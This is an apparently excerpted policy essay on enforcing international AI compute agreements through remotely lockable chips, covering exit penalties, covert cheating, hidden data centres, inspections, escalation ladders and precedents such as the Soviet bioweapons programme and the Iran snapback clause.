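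Roosevelt's freeze is a less encouraging example. It too was a measure short of war, and the United States could have reversed it at any time by restoring the oil, but Japan could not recover the fuel it burned in the meantime. B could not recover lost months of computing either, so its leaders might regard a shutdown as permanent damage even if A called it temporary.

A state is also tempted to use a weapon more often when using it carries less risk. Suppose that without a switch, A would bomb B in 10 crises and half of the bombings would lead to war, for a total of five wars. Now suppose A has a lock that works half the time, and A bombs B when the lock fails. If each working lock has a 10% chance of causing a war, the five working locks cause 0.5 wars on average and the five bombings cause 2.5, so the total in these 10 crises falls from five to three.

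But if A also refuses licences in 30 lesser disputes in which it would never have bombed, the same 10% risk adds three wars and raises the total to six. The lock makes war less likely overall only if A uses it in fewer than 20 of these extra disputes. Making the lock fully reliable would cut the total from six to four, while limiting the unreliable lock to the original 10 crises would cut it to three.

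## Secret violation in place of open withdrawal

A would shut down or bomb B's chips only if it knew that B had left or violated the agreement. B could therefore remain a party, keep renewing its licences and do the forbidden work in secret. Penalizing withdrawal might make B comply, but it might also make B cheat instead of leaving openly.

### When a heavier penalty leads to cheating

If complying is worth 0 to B, its other two options are worth

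leaving = G_L − P

cheating = G_C − d × P

where G_L and G_C are B's gains from leaving and from cheating, P is the penalty, and d is the chance that other parties detect the cheating and impose the penalty. B chooses the better of the two, or complies if both are negative.

The numbers in this example are invented. B gains 10 by leaving the agreement but only 7 by cheating, because secret work has to be smaller and slower.

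| Penalty | Chance of detection | Leaving | Cheating | B's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 6 | 5 | Leave |
| 12 | 50% | −2 | 1 | Cheat |
| 12 | 60% | −2 | −0.2 | Comply |
| 16 | 50% | −6 | −1 | Comply |

Raising the penalty from 4 to 12 stops B from leaving but not from cheating, because B has only a 50% chance of being caught and penalized if it cheats. At that detection rate, B leaves if the penalty is below 6, cheats if it is between 6 and 14, and complies if it is higher. But A cannot raise the penalty indefinitely, because a shutdown deprives B of no more than the value of its licensed computing.

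B prefers cheating to leaving once the penalty exceeds (G_L − G_C) ÷ (1 − d), and stops cheating once it exceeds G_C ÷ d. Better detection narrows the range of penalties at which B cheats. The range disappears when d reaches G_C ÷ G_L, which is 70% here. At higher values of d, B either leaves openly or complies, whatever the penalty.

The formula assumes that B keeps its gain from cheating even if A catches it. Suppose instead that whenever A caught B, it did so early enough to wipe out the gain. Cheating with a penalty of 12 and a 50% chance of detection would then be worth 3.5 − 6 = −2.5, so B would comply. At that penalty, any chance of detection above about 37% would deter cheating. Early detection is therefore worth much more to A than late detection.

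A could also set different penalties, such as 4 for open withdrawal and 20 for proven cheating. B would then withdraw openly, since its payoff would be 6 from withdrawing and −3 from cheating. A would lose a partner but would know that B had left.

### What A loses when B gives no notice

If B withdraws openly, A knows when to start preparing. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, A would have 12 months' notice and, if B had obeyed the rules until then, however long the forbidden work took. In the model of arms agreements in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), a state that openly breaks an agreement faces immediate punishment, whereas one that cheats may go unnoticed long enough to finish its weapon.

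Suppose B's secret project takes 12 months and A has a 5% chance of discovering it in any month. A then has a 46% chance of finding out before the project finishes. When it does, it has on average about six months left to respond. In the other 54% of cases, it has no warning. If B had left openly and then started the same project, A would have had 24 months.

A notice period can encourage secret cheating. In an earlier example, giving 12 months' notice cut B's chance of winning the race from 70% to 50%, and B could avoid that loss by cheating instead. A state can also cheat first and leave later, as North Korea did if the American accusations of secret enrichment were right.

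### Missing chips

Under a verification-based agreement, a government could hide chips in a secret data centre and claim to have lost them (the "missing chips problem"). Aarne and Petrie point out that this excuse works only if chips really go missing at a noticeable rate.

Suppose B has a million chips and normally loses 2% of them a year. If it hides 10,000 and reports them as lost, its reported losses rise from 20,000 to 30,000, which it might blame on a bad year. If normal losses are only 0.1%, the total rises from 1,000 to 11,000, and A will demand an explanation.

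Chip losses are currently high. The research group Epoch AI has collected evidence of chips reaching China despite American export controls, including a *Financial Times* report of more than $1 billion worth smuggled in a few months. American prosecutors have accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting another $2.5 billion worth. Bloomberg's reporting suggests that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported. Some of these claims are unproven, and all of them concern companies evading one country's trade rules. But if smuggling on this scale continued under an agreement, a government could hide a large cluster's chips among the losses.

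Better records would make the excuse less believable. Aarne and Petrie suggest registering chips, inspecting a random sample, and sending failed chips to a trusted facility for destruction. The chips could also log when they were switched off, so owners would have to explain the gaps.

### How well others could find hidden data centres and chip plants

*How to Catch a GPU* estimates how large a hidden data centre could be before other states found it. A site with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. Satellites can usually find such a site if nobody is trying to hide it. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and at 100, nothing visible from outside reveals the site. An automated classifier of satellite images found every data centre above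 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones.

Deliberate concealment makes the search harder. In their survey, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think the largest of these would be difficult to hide. Researchers using public sources have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of the rest. About a million chips would then remain unaccounted for, which sets a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster.

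These estimates are uncertain in both directions. The figure of 10,000 rests on a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better with secret methods. But the survey does not cover consumer graphics chips or whether states would agree to the searches.

The draft treaty's threshold for monitoring is 16 H100s, but satellites reliably find only clusters about 600 times that size or larger. If each H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 1,000 of them would reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in 29 days. A cluster too small for satellites to find reliably could therefore break the treaty's main rule within a month.

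Chip plants are much harder to hide than data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* judges that nobody could secretly build one that made frontier AI chips today, and that this will probably stay true for the next few years. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, and only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. As better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for a violation, cruder secret plants might become useful, but they would still be easier to find than the data centres they supplied.

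*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on searches for secret data centres. If tracking worked, parties would need to find only the chips that a state had hidden before the agreement began. MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty, argues in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* that collecting a very large share of existing chips at the start would leave a cheater few to hide.

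People may also reveal what satellites miss. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the suppliers of a data centre's many specialised parts could help expose it. MIRI adds that a network of small hidden sites would need technicians to visit tens of thousands of places, and that some technicians would probably talk. If each person involved has a 1% chance of reporting the project in a year, the chance of at least one report that year is 87% with 200 people and 26% with 30. These figures assume that people decide independently, which is doubtful where the state watches its scientists closely.

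Aarne and Petrie are less worried about small hidden clusters. Better algorithms help large developers too, so those with the most chips should stay ahead and could use their stronger systems for defence. This argument is reasonable if the agreement lets leading developers keep advancing under safety rules, but much less reassuring if it halts them, because a hidden cluster that kept improving could eventually overtake everyone who complied.

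### Why inspections that reveal enough may reveal too much

A could look for hidden chips by inspecting any building in B at short notice. B might refuse even if it had nothing to hide because, as Coe and Vaynman explain, an inspector checking a military base for forbidden weapons also learns how to attack the base.

In their model, an agreement that needs inspections has to meet two requirements. Inspections must make detection likely enough to deter B from cheating, but must not reveal so much that A would do better to attack or outbuild B than to keep its word. An agreement is possible only if

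t_min ≤ t_max

where t_min is the lowest level of openness that deters B from cheating and t_max is the highest that is still safe for B. If openness carried no military risk, the two sides could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, because B could simply let A see everything.

In the earlier example, a penalty of 12 deters cheating only if the chance of detection exceeds 58%. If B cannot safely accept inspections that would raise that chance above 50%, there is no workable agreement. Doubling the penalty to 24 would cut the required chance to 29%. A severe shutdown could therefore make up for weaker inspections, if A would impose it and B valued its chips that highly.

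Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could watch under construction for years. They did not limit armies or aircraft, where limits would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have exposed how low its military stocks had fallen.

Iraq's obstruction of weapons inspectors before 2003 fits the theory well. The office that had hidden Iraq's weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and the United States was helping people who wanted to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials mostly took Iraq's resistance as a sign of guilt, although Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996. The theory is compatible with Pauly's explanation, that Saddam feared an honest admission would bring new demands.

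The Cold War provides a more hopeful example. Talks on medium-range missiles stalled in the early 1980s over American demands for inspections "anytime, anywhere". They succeeded in 1987 after American officials proposed watching one production site with a sensor that could detect a banned missile without revealing the design of other missiles. Soviet leaders had also decided that inspections would embarrass their military more than weaken it.

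Monitoring known data centres could work in a similar way, since chips might provide proof of compliance without revealing what they computed. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) judges that states could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires chips that inspectors cannot check adequately to be switched off and monitored to ensure they stay off. B could then protect a secret by no longer using those chips.

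Hidden data centres are the harder case because searching for them could take inspectors into military bases and intelligence offices. Even a reliable list of where B's chips are would help A if it later wanted to bomb them. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warns that new technology does not always make arms control easier, because technology that improves monitoring can also improve espionage. An essay in War on the Rocks applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to AI but notes a limit to the comparison. Some arms agreements worked partly because both sides accepted parity and mutual vulnerability, but a state that expects an AI race to bring a lasting monopoly may not settle for parity.

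### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union was an original party to the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it secretly broke the treaty on a vast scale. Shortly before the convention took effect in 1975, it had set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them working on weapons.

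The convention provides for no routine inspections. A party can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. A party can also withdraw on three months' notice, and the text sets no penalty for doing so.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but scientists outside the Soviet Union disagreed about the cause for years. Meselson and colleagues settled the question in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) by showing that most victims had been downwind of the laboratory. Vladimir Pasechnik, the first senior insider from the Soviet biological weapons programme to reach the West, defected in October 1989, more than 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect. Britain and the United States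 then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev mainly in private, and Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

The case supports only part of the substitution argument. The treaty made leaving easy, so a heavy exit penalty did not cause the Soviet Union to choose secrecy. The low chance of detection is a better explanation. With the gains used earlier and no chance of detection, B prefers cheating to leaving once the penalty exceeds 3. For the Soviet Union, the damage to its reputation and the alarm over an open exit could easily have been a large enough penalty. Mutual suspicion also played a part. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the United States was cheating too, until he toured its old facilities in 1991.

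The programme is stronger evidence that secret violations deprive other governments of warning. An open withdrawal in the 1970s would have given them three months' notice, but they learned the scale of the programme only after it had run for well over a decade. Thousands of people kept the secret, which should lower confidence in whistleblowers. The private diplomacy after 1989 also suggests that governments may detect a violation and still not punish it. A might similarly hesitate to lock B's chips if it valued its relations with B's current leader.

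An AI programme should in some respects be harder to hide than a biological weapons programme, which needs neither equipment as rare as frontier chips nor megawatts of power. But the inspection problem could be much the same. In 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's biological sites, but Russia never opened its military laboratories, and the arrangement collapsed.

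### Locking chips that have gone missing

A defender of remote shutdown can reply that it also works against secret violations. If each chip needs its own licence, a missing chip stops working when its current licence expires, even if A doesn't know where the chip is. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this could restore confidence after a genuine loss. Under a ruleset-based agreement, diverted chips would keep running but would still be unable to do forbidden work.

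In the earlier example, with a penalty of 12 and a 50% chance of detection, cheating was worth 7 − 6 = 1 to B. If the lock disabled half of the hidden computing power and B's gain fell in proportion, cheating would be worth 3.5 − 6 = −2.5, and B would comply. With these numbers, removing about 15% of the gain would be enough to stop B from cheating.

The reply fails under several conditions:

- **Broken locks.** B can work on a missing chip without inspectors watching, so the lock has to survive a long and well-funded attack. Training a frontier model would take many broken chips, but Aarne and Petrie note that even a few could be enough to misuse an existing model.
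- **Chips without locks.** Older chips, consumer chips and any that B makes in secret do not need a licence.
- **Licences that B can supply.** If B's own signature is enough, or if every chip accepts the same update file, missing chips can keep running.
- **Permitted small clusters.** A fallback that lets small groups of chips run without a licence also lets hidden ones run.

For chips without locks, the parties would have to rely on a count of existing stocks. Aarne and Petrie expect a count to cover nearly all the relevant chips, because a few large companies own most of them. But they doubt a count could prove that no secret government data centre existed, since a government could press companies to falsify their records.

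The lock is therefore least useful against cheating in an agreement's first years, when most chips lack one and a state's best hidden chips are still close to the frontier. If every new chip has a lock, the hidden stock falls behind as it ages. If each new generation is twice as fast as the last, 10,000 hidden chips match only 2,500 new ones after two generations. But if better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a violation over each generation, the same 10,000 chips can do after two generations what would have taken 40,000 at the start.

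## Partial restrictions as steps of escalation

If A discovers a few thousand hidden chips in B, it may not want to stop every data centre in the country. A key holder can withhold some permissions and keep granting others, so A could begin with a mild restriction and impose harsher ones if B did not respond. The dispute might then end without a general shutdown, but B might also use the time to make itself immune to one.

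### Ladders and recognisable limits

In *On Escalation* (1965), the American strategist Herman Kahn described a crisis as a ladder of 44 rungs, from a political dispute to all-out nuclear war. Six thresholds, including the first use of a nuclear weapon, divided the rungs into groups. Kahn did not think states had to climb the rungs in order. He wanted to show how many choices they had between giving in and total war, and how either side could exploit the fear of further escalation.

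In slides on American cyber strategy, the Hoover Institution (2020) quotes a definition of escalation as an increase in a conflict's intensity or scope that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. By this definition, A can escalate by making what it thinks is a technical adjustment to B's licences, if B thinks it is under attack.

Schelling was more interested in where escalation stops, and argued that limits in war hold best when both sides can recognise them without negotiating. His example in *The Strategy of Conflict* is poison gas. Everyone understands a rule of no gas, but a rule of some gas leaves open how much, where and in what circumstances. A ban on frontier training would be similarly easy to recognise, but if A cut B's computing by 30%, B would wonder why A would not go on to 40%.

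### A ladder for compute

Scher and colleagues envisage pressure that rises from sanctions and visa bans to the disruption of superintelligence projects. The ladder below illustrates what a key holder could do between those extremes.

| Step | Purpose | Can A undo it? | Civilian harm | B's likely counter-move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Formal warning | State the breach, the remedy and a deadline | Fully | None | Deny the breach, hide evidence, stockpile chips |
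| 2. Refusal of updates | Withhold new features and permissions | Fully | Low at first, but security flaws go unrepaired | Keep the old version and search it for weaknesses |
| 3. Cap on cluster size | Slow large training runs | Yes, apart from lost time | Low, unless services need large clusters | Link many small clusters |
| 4. Block on frontier training | Stop the most dangerous work while ordinary services run | Yes, apart from lost time | Low | Disguise training as ordinary use, or move it to hidden chips |
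| 5. Shutdown of selected sites | Stop work at a suspect site | Mostly, but customers may leave | Depends on what else the site runs | Move the work, or lock a site in A |
| 6. General shutdown | Stop all B's licensed chips | Only in part | Severe, unless basic services are exempt | Refuse A's licences, attack the locks, use force |

Refusing updates is a mild step only if the installed version does not expire.

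To be effective, a cap on cluster size has to cover connections between clusters too. At the speed assumed earlier, a single cluster of 16 H100 chips would need about five years to reach the draft treaty's training limit. If B linked 60 such clusters, it would need only about two months, even if slow connections halved their speed.

A block on frontier training requires controls that can distinguish training from inference. Scher and colleagues treat this distinction as the starting point for monitoring chips. Until the chips can detect the difference automatically, the controls depend on inspectors, and B could remove the intermediate steps of escalation by expelling them. A switch that couldn't distinguish training from inference would leave A with only a warning, the shutdown of whole sites, and a general shutdown.

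### Why a smaller threat can deter more

One reason to prefer small steps is that they can be proportionate to the violation. If B exceeds a training limit by a tenth, shutting down its hospitals' AI services would seem excessive to most people, including people in A. Blocking further large runs would stop the misconduct without affecting patients.

A proportionate threat is also more believable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that B would gain 25 from a modest breach. B would lose 100 in a general shutdown, but thinks A is only 20% likely to order one over such a breach, so the expected loss is 20 and B goes ahead. B would lose only 40 from a block on frontier training, but if it thinks A is 80% likely to impose one, the expected loss is 32 and B complies.

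The order reverses if B leaves to race and expects to gain 50. A block that was 90% likely would carry an expected penalty of 36, too little to deter B. If A were now 70% likely to order a general shutdown, the expected penalty would be 70, more than B's expected gain. Small steps can therefore supplement the threat of a general shutdown but can't replace it.

Small steps also leave both governments something to bargain with. If A blocks only frontier training, it can offer to lift the block and can still threaten worse, whereas a general shutdown would already have done most of the harm A can do to B through the chips. A small step also gives B's government a chance to learn whether A's evidence is sound, or whether one of its own agencies has been cheating without its knowledge.

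### What B can do with the time

The same delay lets B remove the chips that A can lock. In the earlier example, B's factories add 19.5 units of uncontrolled computing power a year to a licensed stock of 100. Suppose B starts installing them when it receives the warning, and winning the race is again worth 2. The slower A climbs, the more reliable the lock has to be to keep B from leaving:

| A's approach | Last licensed chip stops | Reliability needed at 19.5 new units a year | Reliability needed at 50 new units a year |
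|---|---|---|---|
| General shutdown at once | Day 90 | 38% | 41% |
| A warning and a block on training first, lasting 90 days together | Day 180 | 40% | 48% |
| Five earlier steps of 90 days each | Day 540 | 51% | Even 100% is too little |

A short ladder of partial restrictions weakens A's threat only slightly. A long one does tolerable damage to the threat against a bloc with weak chip factories, but could eliminate it against a bloc with strong ones. The table leaves out what B's engineers might learn about breaking the locks while they wait, which would make delay more harmful to A.

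Small steps may also tempt B to commit minor breaches. If each one brings only a minor restriction, B can commit those that gain it more than the restriction takes away, and stop before a general shutdown.

Misunderstanding is a more serious danger because it can lead both sides to escalate further than either intended. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* explains how a nuclear-armed state might wrongly conclude that its deterrent was under attack. It might mistake espionage for sabotage, or malware meant for ordinary systems might spread to nuclear ones. Site shutdowns carry a similar risk. If A locks a data centre that it suspects of illegal training, and B's air defences also use that site, B may think A is preparing a first strike.

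Once B has left, each step is compellence, and B's government has to reverse a public decision to get relief. The government may find a return hardest to justify after A has begun to punish B, and gradual escalation gives it repeated chances to refuse.

### The snapback clause in the Iran nuclear deal

The closest precedent for a penalty that takes effect unless others stop it is the snapback clause in Security Council resolution 2231. The resolution endorsed the 2015 deal in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions* describes how the clause worked:

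1. **Notice.** A state in the deal told the Council that another participant was guilty of "significant non-performance".
2. **Thirty days.** The Council could use this time to adopt a resolution that kept the sanctions lifted.
3. **Return.** If it did not, the old sanctions applied again as before.

A permanent member of the Security Council can normally protect a friendly state by vetoing sanctions. Here the vote was on continuing Iran's sanctions relief, so Britain, France or the United States could have ended the relief with a veto, but Russia and China could not use a veto to preserve it.

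Britain, France and Germany started the process in August 2025. They were running out of time because the framework that contained the clause was due to expire in October. Britain said it had offered to extend the framework if Iran resumed cooperation with the IAEA, addressed concerns about its uranium stockpile and returned to serious negotiations.

Iran made a concession during the 30 days, signing an agreement with the IAEA on resuming cooperation. Greece called Iran's recent steps a positive sign but wanted tangible commitments, while Britain said Iran had not met the conditions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. On 19 September, only four of the 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension also won four votes. The sanctions returned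 on 27 September.

Iran called the renewed sanctions "legally void" (Prothom Alo, *Iran sanctions look set to return as last-ditch UN push fails*, 2025) and recalled its ambassadors from the three European countries. Its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, soon said that the new agreement with the IAEA no longer applied, and Iran formally ended it in November. The threat of sanctions had helped produce this concession, which Iran withdrew after the sanctions took effect.

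### Sanctions and strikes

In June 2025, three months before the snapback, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites for 12 days, so not everything Iran did afterwards was a response to sanctions.

The loss of inspections began with the bombing. During the 12-day war, 221 of the 223 legislators present voted for a law requiring the government to suspend cooperation with the IAEA, according to the Iranian news agency Mehr. The conditions for resuming cooperation included the safety of nuclear sites and scientists. The Europeans started the snapback only about two months later.

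Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan to the IAEA on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing started. Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

Iran's own explanations also point to the use of force. Araghchi said in September 2025 that Iran could not trust American negotiators because the United States had attacked during talks (United Nations' *UN / IRAN SANCTIONS VOTE*). A second war began on 28 February 2026, and nuclear sites were attacked again. Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* reports that in November 2026 Iran refused to discuss inspections while the American president was threatening further attacks. On 29 November, Iran's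 nuclear chief said the IAEA could not demand inspections while it declined to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

These explanations are convenient for Iran, and its disputes with inspectors began before the bombing. France's representative told the Council that Iran had stopped carrying out its commitments in 2019, exceeded every limit in the deal and restricted monitoring. The snapback clause existed throughout that period and did not deter those breaches. However, the United States had left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, which took away much of what Iran stood to lose. The Europeans then waited six years to use the clause.

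The renewed UN sanctions have been hard to enforce. They freeze Iranian assets, ban arms deals and penalise missile development, but Russia and China deny that they are in force. The committee that should oversee the sanctions has no chair, and both countries oppose reviving it (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). In September 2026 they also vetoed another year of monitoring by UN experts, although the Council had never approved any members for the panel. The vote was 11 to 2 (Gulf News, 2026, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*).

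The IAEA's board also reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026. Iran then said it would accept inspections as part of a wider diplomatic agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran has not left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but a senior legislator said on 23 November that parliament could quickly pass a withdrawal bill if the leadership wanted one (TASS's *Iran's Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*). Iran's foreign ministry said the government had made no such decision, according to the Russian-language site Vestikavkaza.

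The snapback thus probably ended the IAEA's fragile agreement with Iran, while the strikes and the threat of more explain most of the lost access to bombed sites. The effects of the sanctions and the strikes can't be separated more clearly, because one condition for avoiding sanctions was that Iran restore the cooperation it had suspended over the bombing.

### What the clause suggests about chips

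Snapback sanctions depend on other governments to enforce them. Russia and China could keep trading with Iran because they thought the renewed UN sanctions unlawful. If B's chips need a licence from A, they stop working when A refuses to sign one, even if C considers the refusal illegal, unless C can sign in A's place. A compute lock should therefore hurt more than the UN sanctions, and B's response could be stronger.

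A dispute about lawful use would still matter because it could decide whether C helped B. In 2020, two years after leaving the Iran deal, the United States claimed that the resolution still gave it the right to trigger the snapback (United Nations, 2020). Most Council members rejected the claim. In 2025, Russia said the European states had also lost the right by violating the deal. An AI agreement would need to specify whether a key holder that leaves or breaks the rules may still refuse licences.

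The Europeans had only weeks to use the clause before it expired in October 2025, which left little time to test Iran's agreement with the IAEA. A could feel the same pressure if its power to refuse licences were due to end on a fixed date, or if B were about to free itself from the locks. A short extension in return for partial compliance, such as the one Britain offered, would help only if B could meet the conditions in time.

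### Cyberattacks and physical attacks with similar effects

People in B might respond less angrily to locked chips than to bombed ones. In the survey experiments mentioned earlier, Kreps and Schneider looked for this kind of firebreak, a gap at which a conflict tends to stop spreading. They gave Americans scenarios in which cyber, conventional or nuclear attacks had similar effects on the United States, and asked how the country should respond.

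Respondents were reluctant to retaliate for cyberattacks even when they judged them comparable in magnitude to the other attacks, so damage alone does not explain their reluctance. Kreps and Schneider concluded that the public treats cyberattacks as a separate category, below a threshold that restrains escalation. Farrell and Glaser (2018) make the related point that limits on retaliation may rest on norms and on differences that stand out to both sides, as well as on damage.

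In a survey of 800 people recruited online, reported in The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018), 52% chose to de-escalate a crisis, 30% preferred minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% chose escalatory options. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump cancelled airstrikes but allowed a cyberattack on Iranian computer systems. War on the Rocks reports that Iran's supreme leader blocked any large, direct retaliation.

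Borghard and Lonergan (2019) argue that states rarely answer cyber operations with physical force because the operations usually do limited damage. If they are right, this restraint might not extend to a general shutdown, which could do enormous damage. Kreps and Schneider's comparison of attacks with similar effects suggests that the means of attack matters too, but their evidence comes from surveying the public about hypothetical attacks. In the real cases, governments were responding to mild attacks. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) also considers how the present restraint might end and cyber capabilities might invite war.

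Refusing a licence also differs somewhat from a cyberattack. It could seem milder, because A does not break into B's computers and B agreed to the switch. But if B had complied with the agreement, its public could see the refusal as a betrayal and be angrier than it would be at a hacker.

### Blocs A and B, step by step

Suppose A finds evidence that B is secretly training a model above the agreed limit. B denies it and remains a party to the agreement.

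A issues a **warning** in which it publishes the grounds, names the remedy and sets a 30-day deadline. At 19.5 units a year, B can add fewer than two uncontrolled units in that time, so A risks little by waiting. Iran's September agreement with the IAEA suggests that such a period can produce concessions, but A should decide beforehand how much partial compliance would earn B an extension.

Withholding updates adds little pressure and could leave hospitals with insecure software. It is most useful when it is part of the warning and limited to updates that grant new capabilities.

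To impose a cluster cap, A has to choose a number, and B may interpret any number as the first of several cuts. A cap makes more sense if the agreement already contains one, such as the draft treaty's limit on clusters outside monitored facilities. Otherwise A would do better not to impose one.

A block on frontier training is the strongest candidate for A's first real penalty. B can see that the restriction is limited, ordinary services keep running, and the work that A fears stops. The evidence on cyberattacks applies fairly well, since the block is remote and kills nobody directly. If B also holds A's key, it may respond by blocking frontier training in A. Both sides would then have paused, which is less dangerous than most exchanges of penalties and might suit a government worried about the race itself.

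**Selected sites.** If A still suspects one data centre, it could lock only that site. A would have to name the site in advance, explain the choice and avoid any facility that B's nuclear forces use. Even so, B might suspect a military purpose, and a software fault elsewhere on the same day could look like the start of a general shutdown. B may therefore prefer to let inspectors in if it has nothing to hide at that site.

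In a general shutdown, A stops signing any of B's licences except those for basic services. The survey evidence is weakest for this step because the damage is greatest. B also has the most reason to refuse A's licences in return or to use force. A can justify the step more easily if B has refused inspection and kept training on hidden chips.

If B instead gives 12 months' notice and keeps to the rules during that time, A has no breach to punish and should not start imposing restrictions. A can announce which restrictions will apply on the day B leaves, so that B can weigh them while it can still withdraw its notice. If A waits until B has left to announce them, B will have lost its easiest chance to back down.

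## Whether states would join an agreement that is costly to leave

State A can restrict state B's chips step by step only if B has agreed to install the locks. Governments consider the terms of leaving an agreement before they sign it, so terms harsh enough to keep B from leaving might also deter it from joining.

### Holding members and attracting them

Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, compares an exit clause to an insurance policy. A government that can leave if the bargain turns out badly risks less by joining, so easy exit should attract more states and let them accept stricter duties. But members may then leave, or threaten to, whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and states that expect their partners to leave will put less effort into complying. Strict exit terms discourage this behaviour, but they may prevent an agreement altogether or lead to widespread cheating if compliance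 becomes unexpectedly burdensome.

Strict terms also keep out states that are less serious about complying, as Helfer notes. This helps if the remaining members can cooperate well without them, but it is a serious drawback in an AI agreement because one state outside it might build the system that the members have agreed not to build. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States and China halted development without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

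An example with invented numbers shows how the exit penalty affects B's decision to join. A working agreement is worth 1 to B, and staying out is worth 0.70. Two things can go wrong after B joins, and the example assumes that at most one of them happens:

- A leaves, and B gets 0.4.
- B needs to leave, perhaps because an outside state is catching up. B then gets 0.2 if it stays, or 0.8 minus the penalty if it goes.

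A heavier penalty makes A less likely to leave. Suppose its chance of leaving is 40% with no penalty, 20% with a penalty of 0.2 and 5% with a penalty of 0.7.

| Exit penalty | Value of joining if B has a 10% chance of needing to leave | Value of joining if B has a 40% chance of needing to leave |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| 0.7 | 0.89 | 0.65 |

If B is fairly sure it will want to stay, it joins whatever the penalty and prefers the heaviest one, because that penalty binds A. If B thinks it may well need to leave, it joins only when the penalty is moderate, because it worries that A will leave if there is no penalty. It also expects to be trapped under the heaviest penalty, since leaving would then be worth only 0.1.

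### What the research on exit shows

*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) also finds that a moderate penalty works best, in this case for using an escape clause, which lets a country temporarily suspend some of its obligations without leaving the agreement. In the paper's model, two countries first bargain over the penalty. They then set trade barriers over many periods, and domestic firms may unexpectedly demand protection in any period. If the penalty is too low, governments use the clause constantly and the agreement achieves little, but if it is too high, a government under severe pressure abandons the agreement. With a moderate penalty, the agreement lasts longer than it would with no escape clause.

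Rosendorff and Milner think an escape clause also makes an agreement easier to reach. They cite Fearon's argument that states bargain harder over terms they expect to last. By this reasoning, a chip lock that made withdrawal almost impossible could prolong the negotiations while the AI race continued.

However, the model is a poor guide to an escape clause for AI. A government can raise a tariff for a year and then lower it, but a state that suspended its training limit for a year could keep the AI system it had trained. The two countries in the model are also identical, while the likely parties to an AI agreement differ from each other.

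Most treaties let members leave. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016) found that 70% of the agreements in its sample had withdrawal clauses and 19% had escape clauses. Only about 6% had neither clause and no time limit. Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, so leaving is less unusual than lawyers had assumed. Withdrawals rose over that period, but Helfer cautions that this may only reflect the growing number of states and treaties.

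Omitting a withdrawal clause from a treaty does not reliably keep states from leaving. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union and eight allies left the World Health Organization during the Cold War, although neither organisation's treaty provided for withdrawal. They all returned within a few years, and the organisations treated their absence as a temporary break in participation. A compute lock would make such a break much more damaging to the state that left, and a government whose data centres had stopped might find it harder to return as if nothing had happened.

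*Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) examines notice periods in 86 international agreements and finds that agreements whose members have more reason to defect tend to require longer notice. This pattern shows what negotiators choose when they fear defection, but not whether longer notice keeps members from leaving or encourages states to join.

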